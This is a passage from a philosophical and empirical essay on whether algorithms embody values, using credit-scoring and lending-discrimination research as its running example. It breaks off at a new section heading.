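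On this account, an object can embody a value even when someone uses it for a different purpose. A speed bump embodies traffic safety even if someone installs it on a racetrack to make the driving more exciting. An object can also embody a value through a side effect, provided that the designer wanted that effect. An overpass is meant to carry one road over another, but if Winner was right about Moses, the bridges embody racism because Moses designed them to exclude people and they could do so.

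Van de Poel and Kroes contrast the dike with a hygrometer, which measures humidity. A museum can use a hygrometer to protect paintings, but its function is only to measure. A model that predicts default looks more like the hygrometer. A lender can use its predictions to refuse loans, and a debt-advice charity could use the same predictions to decide whom to call first. The company's approval rule is closer to the dike, since its designers built it to serve a particular end.

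But even for the approval rule, the account leaves out what matters most to borrowers. A lender that counts only its own gains and losses gives borrowers' losses a weight of zero, even if it never decided to. Nobody designed the rule to be indifferent to those losses, so on this account the rule does not embody indifference.

### Harms that nobody intended

Many complaints about technology have this form. In a widely watched 2009 video, an HP camera follows a white woman's face as she moves but does not follow a Black man's. Early colour film reproduced light skin well and dark skin badly, and photo laboratories calibrated their colours with a picture of a white woman. Miller takes such failures as signs of a tacit judgement about which customers mattered. That may be right, but a company working in haste could also have produced a camera that behaves the same way.

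On Heyndels's account, a device can go against a value even if no hidden judgement went into it. It can have a function that nobody intended, because it contributes to something larger, and if it helps to sustain an unfair inequality, it goes against the value of fairness. Its makers may still be to blame if they should have checked. The account is difficult to apply because almost everything contributes to something larger. Heyndels grants that a water bottle on a desk contributes to the global economy. Deciding which contributions count requires a view about which inequalities are unfair and how large a contribution has to be, and one cannot get that view from inspecting the camera.

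Michael Klenk, another philosopher, drops the designer's intentions altogether. He objects that intentions are hard to recover from an object, and that relying on them would mean two physically identical copies could embody different values if their makers had different aims. He also objects that an account based on the original designer's aims cannot explain how an artefact's values change, a point Heyndels takes up. For example, people have used dynamite to kill, although by most accounts Alfred Nobel did not intend that.

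Klenk relies instead on *affordances*, which are the actions an object makes possible for people in given circumstances. A chair affords sitting to an adult but perhaps not to a baby. On his account, an artefact embodies a value if it gives some people an ability that there is reason to welcome or oppose. An assault rifle embodies something bad because it makes killing easy, whatever its designer intended. Someone could also kill with a spoon, so Klenk has to grade affordances by how many people would have the ability, how likely they would be to succeed, and how normal the circumstances are.

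This works easily for the camera, which lets some customers do something that others can't. It also works for indifference. An automated approval rule lets a company turn away thousands of people at almost no cost, and one can ask whether that ability is welcome without knowing what any executive intended. But the answer depends on who normally holds the system. The default model that lets a lender refuse people also lets the charity find people who need help. If the lender gave its model to the charity and stopped using it, the model's value could change even though its weights stayed the same.

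### Values that arise in use

Some critics think this dependence on the user shows that the value was never in the object. *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values* (Johnson and Verdicchio 2024) argues that affordances are relations between things and people. A knife's handle affords gripping only to somebody with a hand. Klenk can answer that an object may have a disposition before anything triggers it, as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it.

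Johnson and Verdicchio raise a more general objection. They do not see how values, which are social ideas whose meaning people keep revising, could be inside code, which is a series of zeros and ones. They hold that technology and society shape each other, a view known as *co-production*. People attribute values to a system because of its effects on things they care about, and those effects come from both the code and the people who use it or respond to it.

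Johnson and Verdicchio's best example is an experiment by Lambrecht and Tucker, who placed a deliberately gender-neutral advertisement for science and technology jobs on a social network. Fewer women than men saw it. The network auctions each space on a user's page, taking into account the advertisers' bids and the chance that the user will click. Companies selling consumer products compete hard to reach younger women, so showing the job advertisement to women cost more. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the gender bias was not in the code, so reading the code would not have revealed it.

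They are right about the bias, but the code did contain a rule for ranking advertisers, which favoured high bids and likely clicks and gave no weight to whether someone missed hearing about a job. On Miller's wider definition, a basis for ranking outcomes is a value. So someone reading the code could have seen that it prioritised paying advertisers, but would have needed the advertisers' bids to find out how this affected women.

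Another of their examples is less convincing. Israel built the Iron Dome anti-missile system to defend Israeli lives. Johnson and Verdicchio ask what happens to that embedded value when Hamas finds a tactic that gets missiles through, and people die even though the code has not changed. Van de Poel's distinction between embodied and realised values already covers this. A dike overtopped by an exceptional flood was still designed for safety, and still protects people from ordinary floods.

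The disagreement is partly about what to count as the system. The lending system contains very little that anyone would call a value if it is only a file of weights, but a good deal more if it includes the approval rule, the staff who apply it and the company's instructions to them. Johnson and Verdicchio worry that talk of values in code encourages people to think better code will solve the problem. In the advertising case, that would mean rewriting the auction without asking why employers have to outbid cosmetics companies to reach women.

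### Opening up a loan system

How much an investigator could learn from a lender's files depends on which part of the system they examine. The *target* is fairly easy to find in the training code, which has to specify the column the model predicts. A reader can see there that the bank predicted payments 90 days late rather than, for instance, financial hardship. The code may not record why the bank chose that target, and managers may have debated the choice for weeks or copied it from another bank. The trained model may not even identify the target, because it can be just a set of weights that turns an application into a number.

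The *threshold* is even easier to find but harder to interpret. The lender in the earlier example counts only its own profit and has a cut-off of 10 percent. Suppose another lender also gains 100 from a repaid loan but loses 700 on a default instead of 900, because it recovers more by reselling cars. Suppose it also counts a benefit of 100 to the borrower from repaying and a harm of 1,100 from defaulting. Its total gain is 200 and its total loss 1,800, so its cut-off is 200/2,000, also 10 percent. The first lender gives borrowers a welfare weight of zero and the second gives them the same weight as itself, but both have the same number in their code. This is Pitt's double-headed arrow again, although here a spreadsheet of the lender's gains and losses would show which weight it used.

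The *data* show who is included and what the bank recorded about them, but not who is missing. A table of 50,000 past loans looks complete, and nothing in it marks the applicants whom loan officers turned away. If the builders used reject inference, the outcomes they guessed for those applicants may look just like real ones unless somebody labelled them.

The *learned weights* are the hardest part to read. An engineer chose each measurement on a bridge drawing for a reason that an investigator can ask about, but nobody chose the individual weights of a trained model. The learning algorithm adjusted them to reduce the model's errors, so Miller's question about what could justify a feature has the same answer for every weight.

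A weight also has no meaning by itself. Suppose that, in a bank's records, every customer has spent the same number of years at their current address as with their current bank. A scorecard could give 10 points for each year at the address and none for years with the bank. A second could give 5 points for each year of either, and a third could give 10 for each year with the bank and none for the address. All three would give every past customer the same score, although the first seems to reward a settled home and the third loyalty to a bank. But they would give 0, 30 and 60 points to a new applicant who has been with her bank for six years and has just moved house. Real records rarely match so exactly, but when two features are closely related, the data may do little to settle how the weight is divided between them.

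A missing feature can also mislead. A model with no column for age may still use the length of a person's credit history, which a 20-year-old has had little time to build. Someone who saw that the design left out age might wrongly conclude that age made no difference to the scores.

### What a readable model shows

Some of these problems shrink if the lender uses an *interpretable* model, one simple enough for a person to follow from the application to the score, such as a printed scorecard with a dozen features. A large neural network instead passes the features through layers of calculations with thousands or millions of weights, few of which correspond to anything a loan officer would recognise.

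With a scorecard, an applicant can see that a missed payment took 40 points off her score and that paying off a credit card would add 15. A regulator can spot the points given for surnames and ask the lender to remove them. The advantage is that people can contest a particular feature without guessing at anyone's motives.

A car lender's scorecard is a table of points that describes only how the model calculates. A reader cannot tell from it whether the builders' target was full repayment or no default in the first year, what they assumed about rejected applicants, or whose losses they counted in setting the cut-off.

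Rieder, Gordon and Sileno (2023), in *Mapping Value(s) in AI*, make a similar point about YouTube's recommendations. They argue that even access to the source code or the trained model would leave much unexplained, including why design decisions were made and how the company judges whether the system is working. Methods for explaining a model's outputs usually need the company's cooperation, and tend not to address why there should be an automated system at all.

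Rieder and colleagues suggest gathering evidence from around the system, an approach they take from research on secretive security agencies. For a lender, this could mean reading the textbooks its modellers learned from, its contracts with investors, the tests a model must pass before release, and the company's public statements. They also treat the choice of what to disclose as evidence. If a lender publishes its scorecard but not its estimates of what a default costs, outsiders can easily check the points but cannot check whose losses it counted.

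## Must every learning system contain values?

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson concludes in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that even a superhuman engineer with no interests of her own could not build a value-free algorithm. She reaches this conclusion after setting aside engineers who are biased or under pressure to make money. Her claim covers the algorithms that lenders and courts use, but not imaginary ones that run on invented data and affect nobody.

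### The value-free ideal

Her argument comes from a long dispute about whether scientists can consider only the facts. Facts by themselves never single out a general rule, a problem philosophers call *underdetermination*. The three scorecards described earlier gave every past customer the same score, yet they gave 0, 30 and 60 points to a woman who had just moved house. More records would rule out some scorecards, but others would always remain, including an absurd one that matches the best scorecard until next Tuesday and reverses every prediction after that.

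The question of whether every learning system must contain values stems from David Hume's problem of induction. We expect the future to resemble the past, but our only evidence is that it has done so before, and relying on that evidence already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Anyone who learns from examples therefore has to add something to them. Johnson calls these additions "canons of inference". They include rules for updating beliefs, a preference for simple theories, and the limits that engineers put on a model.

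According to the *value-free ideal*, scientists need such canons, but the canons should reflect only *epistemic* values, the ones that help people find the truth. Thomas Kuhn gave the usual list in 1977: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Social and political values may influence what a scientist studies but not what she concludes. On this view, a bank could offer car loans purely for profit and still produce a value-free estimate that an applicant has an 8 percent risk of default, as long as the estimate depended only on evidence and epistemic values.

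Johnson's case against the ideal in machine learning goes like this:

1. A learning algorithm draws conclusions that go beyond its data.
2. The data fit many different conclusions, so designers need canons to narrow them down.
3. The value-free ideal allows only epistemic canons.
4. Nobody can separate epistemic canons from social and political values.
5. So no algorithm that people put to use could be value-free, even in principle.

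The first two steps are hard to dispute. Johnson defends the fourth in two ways, both building on the work of the philosopher Helen Longino.

### Epistemic and social values

Johnson's *justification* argument concerns how people choose their canons. Longino's alternative to Kuhn's list includes novelty and applicability to human needs. Novelty favours theories that depart from accepted ones, whereas consistency, which is on Kuhn's list, favours theories that agree with them. If the accepted theories have ignored women, insisting on consistency helps to keep things as they are, so someone who wants change has a reason to prefer novelty. Johnson concludes that social values guide the choice either way. Similarly, an engineer who picks a simple model over a flexible one has to justify the choice, usually by referring to what the system is for.

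The *constitutive* argument is that a value such as simplicity takes on the social arrangements in which people apply it. In 1992 American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien at the same recommended dose for men and women, after trials that ignored average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice the appropriate dose. Many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Assuming a single kind of patient was simpler, but that patient was male. Johnson compares simplicity in such cases to a zip code that stands in for race.

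The same thing could happen in lending. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 borrowers with short credit histories. Of the 900 who grew up in the country, 20 percent defaulted. The other 100 are immigrants whose histories are short only because they arrived recently, and 5 percent of them defaulted. A simple scorecard that treats all 1,000 alike puts everyone's risk at 18.5 percent, so a bank with a 10 percent cut-off refuses them all, including the immigrants.

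However, both the pill and the scorecard are also examples of inaccuracy. A separate dose for women would have been better medicine by Kuhn's own standards, and a separate estimate for immigrants would predict better. A defender of the value-free ideal could admit that simplicity does harm when it reduces accuracy. The argument is more persuasive when the data can't show which option is more accurate. If the bank had records of only 20 immigrants, one of whom defaulted, the difference between their default rate and everyone else's might well be luck. The bank would then have to decide whether to treat immigrants like everyone else until it knew more, and it might know so little because it had rarely lent to them.

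*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) gives an example in which accuracy itself is ambiguous. One type of model may predict better than another when data are scarce and worse when data are plentiful. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, typically needs a lot of data and computing power to do well. Its success in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest helped to make it dominant, but Dotan and Milli argue that researchers also began testing models mostly under the conditions that suit it. A lender with 2,000 records can test which model works best on that many, but a research field has no natural test size, and the one it picks favours some users over others.

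### The cost of being wrong

A separate argument works even if epistemic values are pure. In 1953 Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Johnson's adaptation of Rudner's example, engineers should demand more certainty about seat-belt buckles than about trouser-belt buckles. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake *inductive risk*. Heather Douglas later added that scientists have a duty to consider the effects of their errors because the public treats them as authorities.

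Johnson's machine-learning example is a program that detects people. Accuracy of 75 percent is inconvenient but acceptable for switching on office lights, whereas it would be lethal in a self-driving car.

The lender's cut-off, *g*/(*g* + *L*), fits this argument because it contains only the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid (*g*) and the cost of approving someone who defaults (*L*).

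Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. One could defend Compas, the risk tool used in American courts, in the same way, since its seller describes the score as an assessment that comes before any plan for a defendant. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 8 percent is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 8 percent. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence does not involve accepting anything. Johnson does not settle this, but she points out that most machine-learning programs classify people rather than just report probabilities, and that risk scores do sway judges.

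Rudner's side can also make a more mundane argument about models that rely on incomplete records. In the earlier example of reject inference, the estimated risk for the same applicants was either 10 or 14 percent, depending on the builders' assumption. With a cut-off of 12 percent, the bank approves these applicants on the first estimate and refuses them on the second. If the builders guess too low, the bank loses money, and if they guess too high, reliable people go without loans. The builders could report the whole range, but the bank would still have to decide which mistake it would rather make.

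Mistakes can also fall unevenly on different groups. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica analysed more than seven thousand Compas scores and found that the tool was almost twice as likely to wrongly label Black defendants as future criminals as it was to mislabel white defendants this way. Later work showed that some kinds of equal treatment are incompatible. Suppose a lender flags risky applicants in two groups of 1,000, where 200 people in the first group and 100 in the second would default. In each group, the lender flags half of those who would default, and half of the people flagged would repay. The lender therefore wrongly flags 100 of the 800 people who would repay in the first group, or 12.5 percent, but only 50 of the 900 in the second, or 5.6 percent. If the lender makes these rates equal, the flag will either miss a larger share of defaulters in one group or be less reliable there.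 The conflict disappears only if the predictions are perfect or both groups default at the same rate.

Justin Biddle argues in *On Predicting Recidivism* (2020) that designers of such tools make trade-offs of this kind throughout their work. He distinguishes six stages, illustrated here with choices a lender might face.

| Stage | A lender's choice |
|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Predict missed payments, or predict hardship caused by the loan |
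| Data | Use many old records, or fewer recent ones that fit today's economy better |
| Accuracy and explainability | Use a network that makes fewer mistakes, or a scorecard whose mistakes applicants can spot |
| Fairness | Even out false alarms between groups, or keep the flag equally reliable in each |
| Outputs | Give staff a yes or no, or a percentage they may misread |
| Transparency in use | Publish the scoring rules so that people can contest them, or hide them so that people can't game them |

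Sterkenburg notes that Biddle sometimes uses "algorithm" for the learning procedure and sometimes for the model it produces. Someone could therefore accept that values enter at all six stages and still argue that the learning itself, the step from data to model, is value-free.

### No free lunch

Ravit Dotan argues from the *no-free-lunch theorems* that every learning system must contain values. These theorems show that any learning algorithm will very probably predict badly in some possible situations.

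Suppose three kinds of applicant are missing from a bank's records, and each kind either repays or defaults. That makes eight possible patterns. Any set of three guesses is entirely right in one pattern and entirely wrong in another, and it averages one and a half correct guesses across all eight. A sophisticated algorithm therefore does no better on this average than guessing by coin toss.

According to Sterkenburg, Dotan's 2021 argument has three steps. Without assumptions about the problem, predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another. Other epistemic virtues, such as simplicity, can't provide a reason either unless somebody can justify them without appealing to accuracy, which is hard. Non-epistemic values are then natural candidates for providing one. Dotan sees an advantage in starting from a theorem, because critics can dismiss a case like Ambien as a product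 of its time and place.

The example with eight patterns works only if all eight are equally likely. If the missing applicants differ from known ones only by earning a few dollars more, a pattern in which they behave completely differently is much less likely than one in which they behave the same. Sterkenburg makes this objection to the strong version of the theorem, on which all hypotheses have the same expected accuracy. That version in effect assumes that the world is too random to learn from. But he thinks Dotan needs only the weaker result that every method fails in some situations, which he considers just a precise statement of underdetermination. He disputes her other two steps.

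### What engineers can justify by accuracy

Sterkenburg separates a learning algorithm into a general rule for learning and a set of assumptions about the subject. One common rule, *empirical risk minimisation*, is to pick the model from a fixed set of candidates that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. This rule guarantees that, if the set is limited enough and the data plentiful enough, the chosen model will very probably predict new cases nearly as well as the best model in the set. The guarantee holds whatever the pattern in the data, as long as old and new cases are independent draws from the same source.

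The set of models has to be limited because otherwise some model will fit by luck. Ten borrowers can repay or default in 1,024 patterns. If the set contains a model for every pattern, one will match the bank's records perfectly whatever happened, so the match is no evidence that it will be right about the eleventh borrower. The theory recommends a simple set of models only for the sake of accuracy, so engineers can rely on this reasoning whatever their politics.

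The guarantee does not ensure that even the best model in the set predicts well. For that, engineers need assumptions about the subject, which they can also choose for accuracy. A lender might consider only models in which risk changes gradually with income, because it believes that borrowers earning $30,000 and $30,100 behave much alike. This belief about borrowers may be false, but the lender adopts it to predict better.

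Hume's problem can be pressed further by asking what ultimately justifies such beliefs. Sterkenburg answers that if nothing does, then social values don't either, because otherwise they would have solved the problem of induction. Johnson suggests that people have to stop justifying somewhere, and that stopping is a practical decision. Sterkenburg replies that this assumes designers have to make such a decision. He seems right that the lack of an epistemic reason does not automatically let a political one take its place.

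Still, he does not think engineers can rely on epistemic reasons alone. His example is a program that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They trained a neural network on small greyscale images of digits from zip codes on mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. The network assigned each image a label from 0 to 9.

The network's designers built what they knew about shapes into its structure to make it more accurate. A detector that finds a useful stroke in one corner of an image will probably be useful in other corners, so they made different parts of the network share the same weights. They also knew that a 7 is still a 7 if the writer puts it slightly further to the left. Building in this knowledge left fewer weights to learn, and the designers cited the theory that a more limited set of models generalises better.

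Other choices were sensible but not required for accuracy, and had more to do with convenience. The designers measured error as the average squared error of the network's ten outputs, rather than the more obvious count of misread digits. Training improves the network through many tiny adjustments, and a tiny adjustment usually leaves the count unchanged, while the squared error changes smoothly. The designers also had to choose random starting weights and a mathematical function for the network's units.

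The measure of error, or *loss function*, matters more in lending. Suppose one model misses 10 defaulters and wrongly flags 60 people who would repay, while another misses 20 defaulters and wrongly flags 30. Counting every mistake equally favours the second model, with 50 mistakes against 70. But if missing a defaulter costs the lender 900 and wrongly flagging a good customer costs 100, the first model is better, with losses of 15,000 against 21,000. Training with these costs would therefore select a different model from the same data.

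Sterkenburg at first treats the loss function as part of stating the problem, before any learning begins, so the lender decides what accuracy means and the algorithm then optimises for it. But the digit reader's designers chose its loss function partly to suit their training method, and he concedes that stating the problem and learning are hard to separate in practice. He also leaves open whether convenience belongs in the same category as the social and ethical values that concern Johnson. Saving computing time hardly seems political for the digit reader, but a lender's decision to count a missed default nine times as heavily as a lost customer affects who gets credit.

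His defence of epistemic reasons is also weaker for today's large neural networks. These have so many weights that the classical theory would not predict good performance on new cases, yet they often perform very well, and nobody fully understands why. Their designers may still aim at accuracy, but they have less theory to justify their methods.

### Causes, effects and reasons

The claim that every system contains values can also be true for uninteresting reasons. Sterkenburg uses the philosopher Zina Ward's distinction between values that cause a choice, or that a choice affects, and values that are reasons for it. The digit reader was built because people wanted machines to read zip codes, so values were among the causes of everything in it, including its starting weights. The machine could also replace postal workers, so the choice to build it affected things people care about. In these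 two senses, almost all science and useful technology are value-laden.

Asking for reasons is more informative because the answer can differ from one choice to the next. The wish to automate the post was a reason to start the project, but not a reason to make parts of the network share weights. The earlier distinction between reasons that motivate someone and reasons that would justify a choice is also Ward's.

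These arguments show that calling a deployed system neutral is not enough to defend it. Someone chose its target and decided which mistakes were tolerable, and neither choice follows from the data alone. Johnson also concludes that if no algorithm can be free of values, it makes no sense to demand that one should be. Critics therefore can't reject a proposal to adjust risk scores for fairness merely because it brings ethics into the design.

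But a digit reader and a loan offer with hidden fees both contain values in this sense, so the argument does not show what is wrong with the loan offer. The remaining task is to tell legitimate influences of values from illegitimate ones, which *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* calls the value demarcation problem. Some people address it by naming acceptable values, such as fairness, and others by looking at consequences, often only at how well a model performs. Douglas instead proposes restricting the role of values. They may help determine how much evidence is enough, but they may not directly determine the conclusion. A bank could then demand stronger evidence before refusing an applicant, but it could not record a higher risk than its evidence supported just because it disliked the applicant's neighbourhood.

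The paper proposes judging any such answer by whether it leads to systems that suit their purpose, users and setting. A medical tool that was accurate in one country might fail in another because doctors there trust it too much. This test is useful when moving systems between places, but a lender's hidden fees may suit the lender's purpose perfectly. The paper allows that some purposes are unacceptable, but suitability can't show which ones, so the test depends largely on a separate judgement about purposes.

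### One hundred papers

Researchers can also examine which values people in machine learning profess. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They chose the papers for their influence rather than at random. They defined a "value" as a property that people consider desirable in a certain kind of thing, such as speed in an antelope. This definition is looser than Ward's, which treats values as reasons for a choice.

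The team read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line, more than 3,500 sentences in all. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights, and added other values as they found them. Two people independently annotated 40 percent of the papers and agreed 87 percent of the time on which values were present. Much of that agreement could be chance, because most sentences express few of the 75 values on the list. Agreement on a measure that corrects for chance was 0.45, which counts as moderate. They agreed more closely on which values were most common overall.

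| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation to new cases | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Autonomy, justice, respect for persons | 0% each |

Of the 100 papers, 68 did not mention any need in society that their work might serve, and only 4 rigorously explained how their work connected to one. Ninety-eight did not mention possible harm, one mentioned it, and one discussed it. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24 percent in 2008 and 2009 to 55 percent a decade later.

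The most common values are much like those on Kuhn's list. Birhane and colleagues argue that these values become political through the way researchers apply them. For example, papers usually measure performance as an average in which each case counts equally. Suppose one model is right about 95 percent of 9,000 people in a majority and 60 percent of 1,000 people in a minority, while another is right about 90 percent of each group. The first has the higher average accuracy, 91.5 percent to 90 percent, although it does much worse for the minority.

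Birhane and colleagues also found that, among papers that valued efficiency, only 15 percent valued using few resources. Most treated efficiency as a way to build larger systems, which the team thinks favours powerful companies. The counts are better evidence of what researchers emphasise than of who benefits, since a faster method can also help a university with old computers.

Conference papers are public arguments aimed at reviewers, so they show what authors expect their field to reward, which may not be everything those authors care about. The papers studied almost never mentioned harm, but this may reflect when they were written, as NeurIPS has since introduced statements on broader impacts. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) covers more of computer science, but only analyses abstracts. Birhane and colleagues had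 found that keyword searches and simple classifiers missed values that authors expressed subtly.

Such surveys are indirect evidence about a deployed lending system. A bank may take its training method from published research, along with the habit of judging a model by its average accuracy. But the conference paper behind the method won't contain the bank's cut-off for approving loans or its estimate of what a default costs.

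## Are an algorithm's values worse than those of the people it replaces?

If every working system contains values, so does a loan officer's judgment. Credit managers who guessed at an applicant's character from their neighbourhood were applying their own standard, and so were committees that set a maximum ratio of debt to income. Even a paper form that asks about marital status reflects somebody's view of who deserves credit. Anyone who wants to scrap a scoring system because it contains values has to say who would decide instead, since the replacement will have values too.

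People also apply their values unevenly. At one British lender, an applicant's chance of getting a loan differed by 36 percentage points between the strictest and most lenient examiners. Even a bad scorecard gives applicants with identical files the same score. Staff at the American car lender's dealerships often kept no formal record of what applicants told them, so nobody could later check whether the staff had treated similar applicants alike.

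A good objection to an algorithm therefore has to compare it with the person it replaces. The objection might be that the algorithm's values are worse than the loan officer's, or that fewer people can inspect them. Economists have gathered a fair amount of evidence on such comparisons, and it doesn't consistently favour algorithms or people.

### What the loan examiners were maximising

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied 45,507 first-time applicants to a British lender that charged about 600 percent interest a year on loans averaging just under £300. The lender's 254 examiners decided who got a loan but could not change the amount or the interest rate.

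The economist Gary Becker proposed testing for bias in lending by comparing the profitability of *marginal* borrowers, the ones who only just got a loan. If marginal immigrants are more profitable than marginal native-born borrowers, examiners have been demanding more of immigrants. Comparing the average borrower from each group can mislead, because a group with more very safe applicants will have a more profitable average borrower even when everyone faces the same cut-off.

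Dobbie and colleagues identified marginal borrowers using the lender's blind rotation system, which in effect assigned applicants at random to the examiners on duty, though immigrants went to examiners of the same background. Suppose a lenient and a strict examiner each see 1,000 similar applicants. The lenient examiner lends to 700 and the strict one to 600, and the lenient examiner's customers bring in £33,000 more in total. The 100 extra loans must account for the difference, so a marginal borrower is worth £330. The study's actual estimate was £333.

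Dobbie and colleagues first measured long-run profit, the total a customer paid during the study period minus the total the lender paid out. Marginal native-born applicants brought in £197, and marginal immigrants brought in £570 more. Marginal older applicants brought in £348 more than younger ones. They found no significant difference between men and women.

They then repeated the test using default on the first loan and no longer found evidence of bias. Marginal immigrant applicants defaulted 2.5 percentage points less often than marginal native-born applicants, and older applicants 14.4 points less often than younger ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. The margins of error are around 20 points either way, so some bias by this measure remains possible.

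The examiners' pay explains why the two tests differ. An examiner's bonus rose with the number of loans issued and fell with the number that defaulted within the first few months. The company made most of its money from customers who kept topping up their loans over a year or two, but examiners left so quickly that it could hardly pay them for results that far off. Immigrants and older applicants were more likely to default early than others who were equally profitable in the long run, perhaps because they had less cash to absorb a shock. Even an unprejudiced examiner would therefore turn away profitable immigrants to protect the bonus. Prejudice is a weaker explanation because immigrants usually met examiners of their own background.

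The examiners took this value from the company's bonus contract and applied it much as a model applies its target. A model trained to predict early default would have tended to refuse the same people for the same reason.

### Mortgages online and face to face

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, compared online mortgage lenders with traditional ones. Their method relies on the fact that American lenders often don't bear the losses when a borrower defaults. Two government-sponsored companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, guarantee many mortgages, and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures others. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge a fee based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. If two borrowers' loans carry the same fee, a difference in their interest rates can't be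 compensation for the risk of default.

Latino and Black borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Bartlett and colleagues put the total cost at more than $450 million a year. In a widely quoted 2019 draft, they had estimated the gap at 0.079 percentage points on loans to buy a home and 0.036 on refinancing. The larger gap adds about $240 a year in interest on a $300,000 loan.

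The draft also reported that online lenders' gaps were about 40 percent smaller than those of face-to-face lenders. In the published version, online lenders' gaps were similar to those of other lenders on loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They were smaller only on FHA loans made from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

So moving the application online did not reliably remove the gap. A pricing formula can charge minority borrowers more without anyone disliking them, for example by raising rates where few lenders compete. Borrowers can also pay more up front to get a lower rate, and if white borrowers do so more often, some of the gap in rates reflects that choice.

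The 2019 draft found discrimination in rejections by face-to-face lenders but not by online ones. More recent evidence suggests that human lenders were less biased than this implies. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential application data that included the recommendations of automated underwriting systems. These systems don't consider race, but they approved minority applicants less often because those applicants tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to what they owned or earned. Such risk factors also explained most of the difference in lenders' own rejections. Bhutta and colleagues attribute at least part of the remaining gap of one or two percentage points to risk factors missing from their data.

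Adjusting for risk factors in this way can hide discrimination, though. In 1971, the US Supreme Court ruled against the Duke Power Company, which had required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. A statistician who compared only employees with the same education might have found no racial gap in promotions, because the comparison would have removed the differences in education through which the rule excluded Black employees.

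*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that avoids this. The test uses all the available information to estimate the benefit of a decision, then compares how often people from different groups receive that decision when the estimated benefit is the same. The paper applies it to 2.2 million police stops in New York, where the benefit of a frisk is finding a weapon. Officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians 13 to 14 percentage points more often than white ones. Adjusting for everything the officers had recorded cut the gap to 3 or 4 points, but among people with the same estimated chance of carrying a weapon it was about 15 points. Officers had often recorded "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but a poor guide to who had a weapon.

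Credit scores predict default much better than furtive movements predict weapons, so the problem may be small for Bhutta and colleagues' result. But a lender can still give a score more weight than its link to repayment justifies. The new test could detect this in a person or a program, but only if someone first decides what counts as the benefit. Jung and colleagues suggest expected profitability for lending. The British examiners would probably fail the test if the benefit were long-run profit, but might pass if it were avoiding early default.

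### When a better model replaces a simpler one

Many lenders stopped relying on loan officers' judgement long ago, so for them machine learning replaces an older formula. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compares traditional default models with machine-learning ones, using American mortgage data. The newer models predicted default better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from them.

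One way this can happen is through *flexibility*. Suppose equal numbers of borrowers have low, middle and high incomes, evenly spaced, and that 20, 6 and 4 percent of them default. A model restricted to a straight line would estimate 18, 10 and 2 percent. A flexible model matches all three actual rates, so middle-income borrowers look safer than they did under the straight line, and the others look riskier. A group with few middle-income members therefore looks riskier on average, even though the model treats everyone with the same income alike.

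The other way is *triangulation*, in which a model reconstructs a characteristic that the lender left out. Suppose borrowers from one group default more often because they have less family wealth to fall back on, and a certain combination of income, loan size and location is found mostly in that group. A flexible model may detect that combination and assign everyone who has it something close to the group's average risk.

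When Fuster and colleagues put the predictions into a simple model of the credit market, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates both between and within racial groups. Most of the change came from the flexibility of the machine-learning models, so removing stand-ins for race would leave much of the effect in place. Their results also suggest that approvals would probably rise for every group, while average interest rates could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

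These results show that a more accurate model can be worse for some groups than the model it replaces. They don't show how either model would compare with a loan officer, and the effects on prices come from a simulated market.

### Questioning a model

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms could make discrimination much easier to detect. A loan officer accused of bias can give some other reason for a refusal, and may sincerely believe it. With an algorithm, investigators can ask for the data, the outcome it was trained to predict and the features it could use. They can also rerun an application with one detail changed, which they can't do with a loan officer's past decision.

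In the British study, Dobbie and colleagues needed tens of thousands of applications, near-random assignment and the lender's private payment records to work out what the examiners were maximising. An investigator could find this out for a model by looking up the name of the target column.

Investigators can use this advantage without understanding the model's weights, because they can learn from its outputs. However, the simplest experiment, changing an applicant's race on paper, is nearly useless for a lender that leaves race out, since the output stays the same. Investigators have to compare groups at the same level of risk, as Jung and colleagues do, which requires records of outcomes.

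They also need access. Kleinberg and his co-authors say the benefits will not come automatically and want rules that make companies keep the relevant records and open them to examination. Without such rules, a lender can keep its model as secret as a loan officer's thoughts. Human procedures can have readable parts too. The most informative document at the British lender was the bonus contract, but the company chose to keep its exact terms confidential, and that choice did not depend on whether people or software made the decisions.

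### One score for everybody

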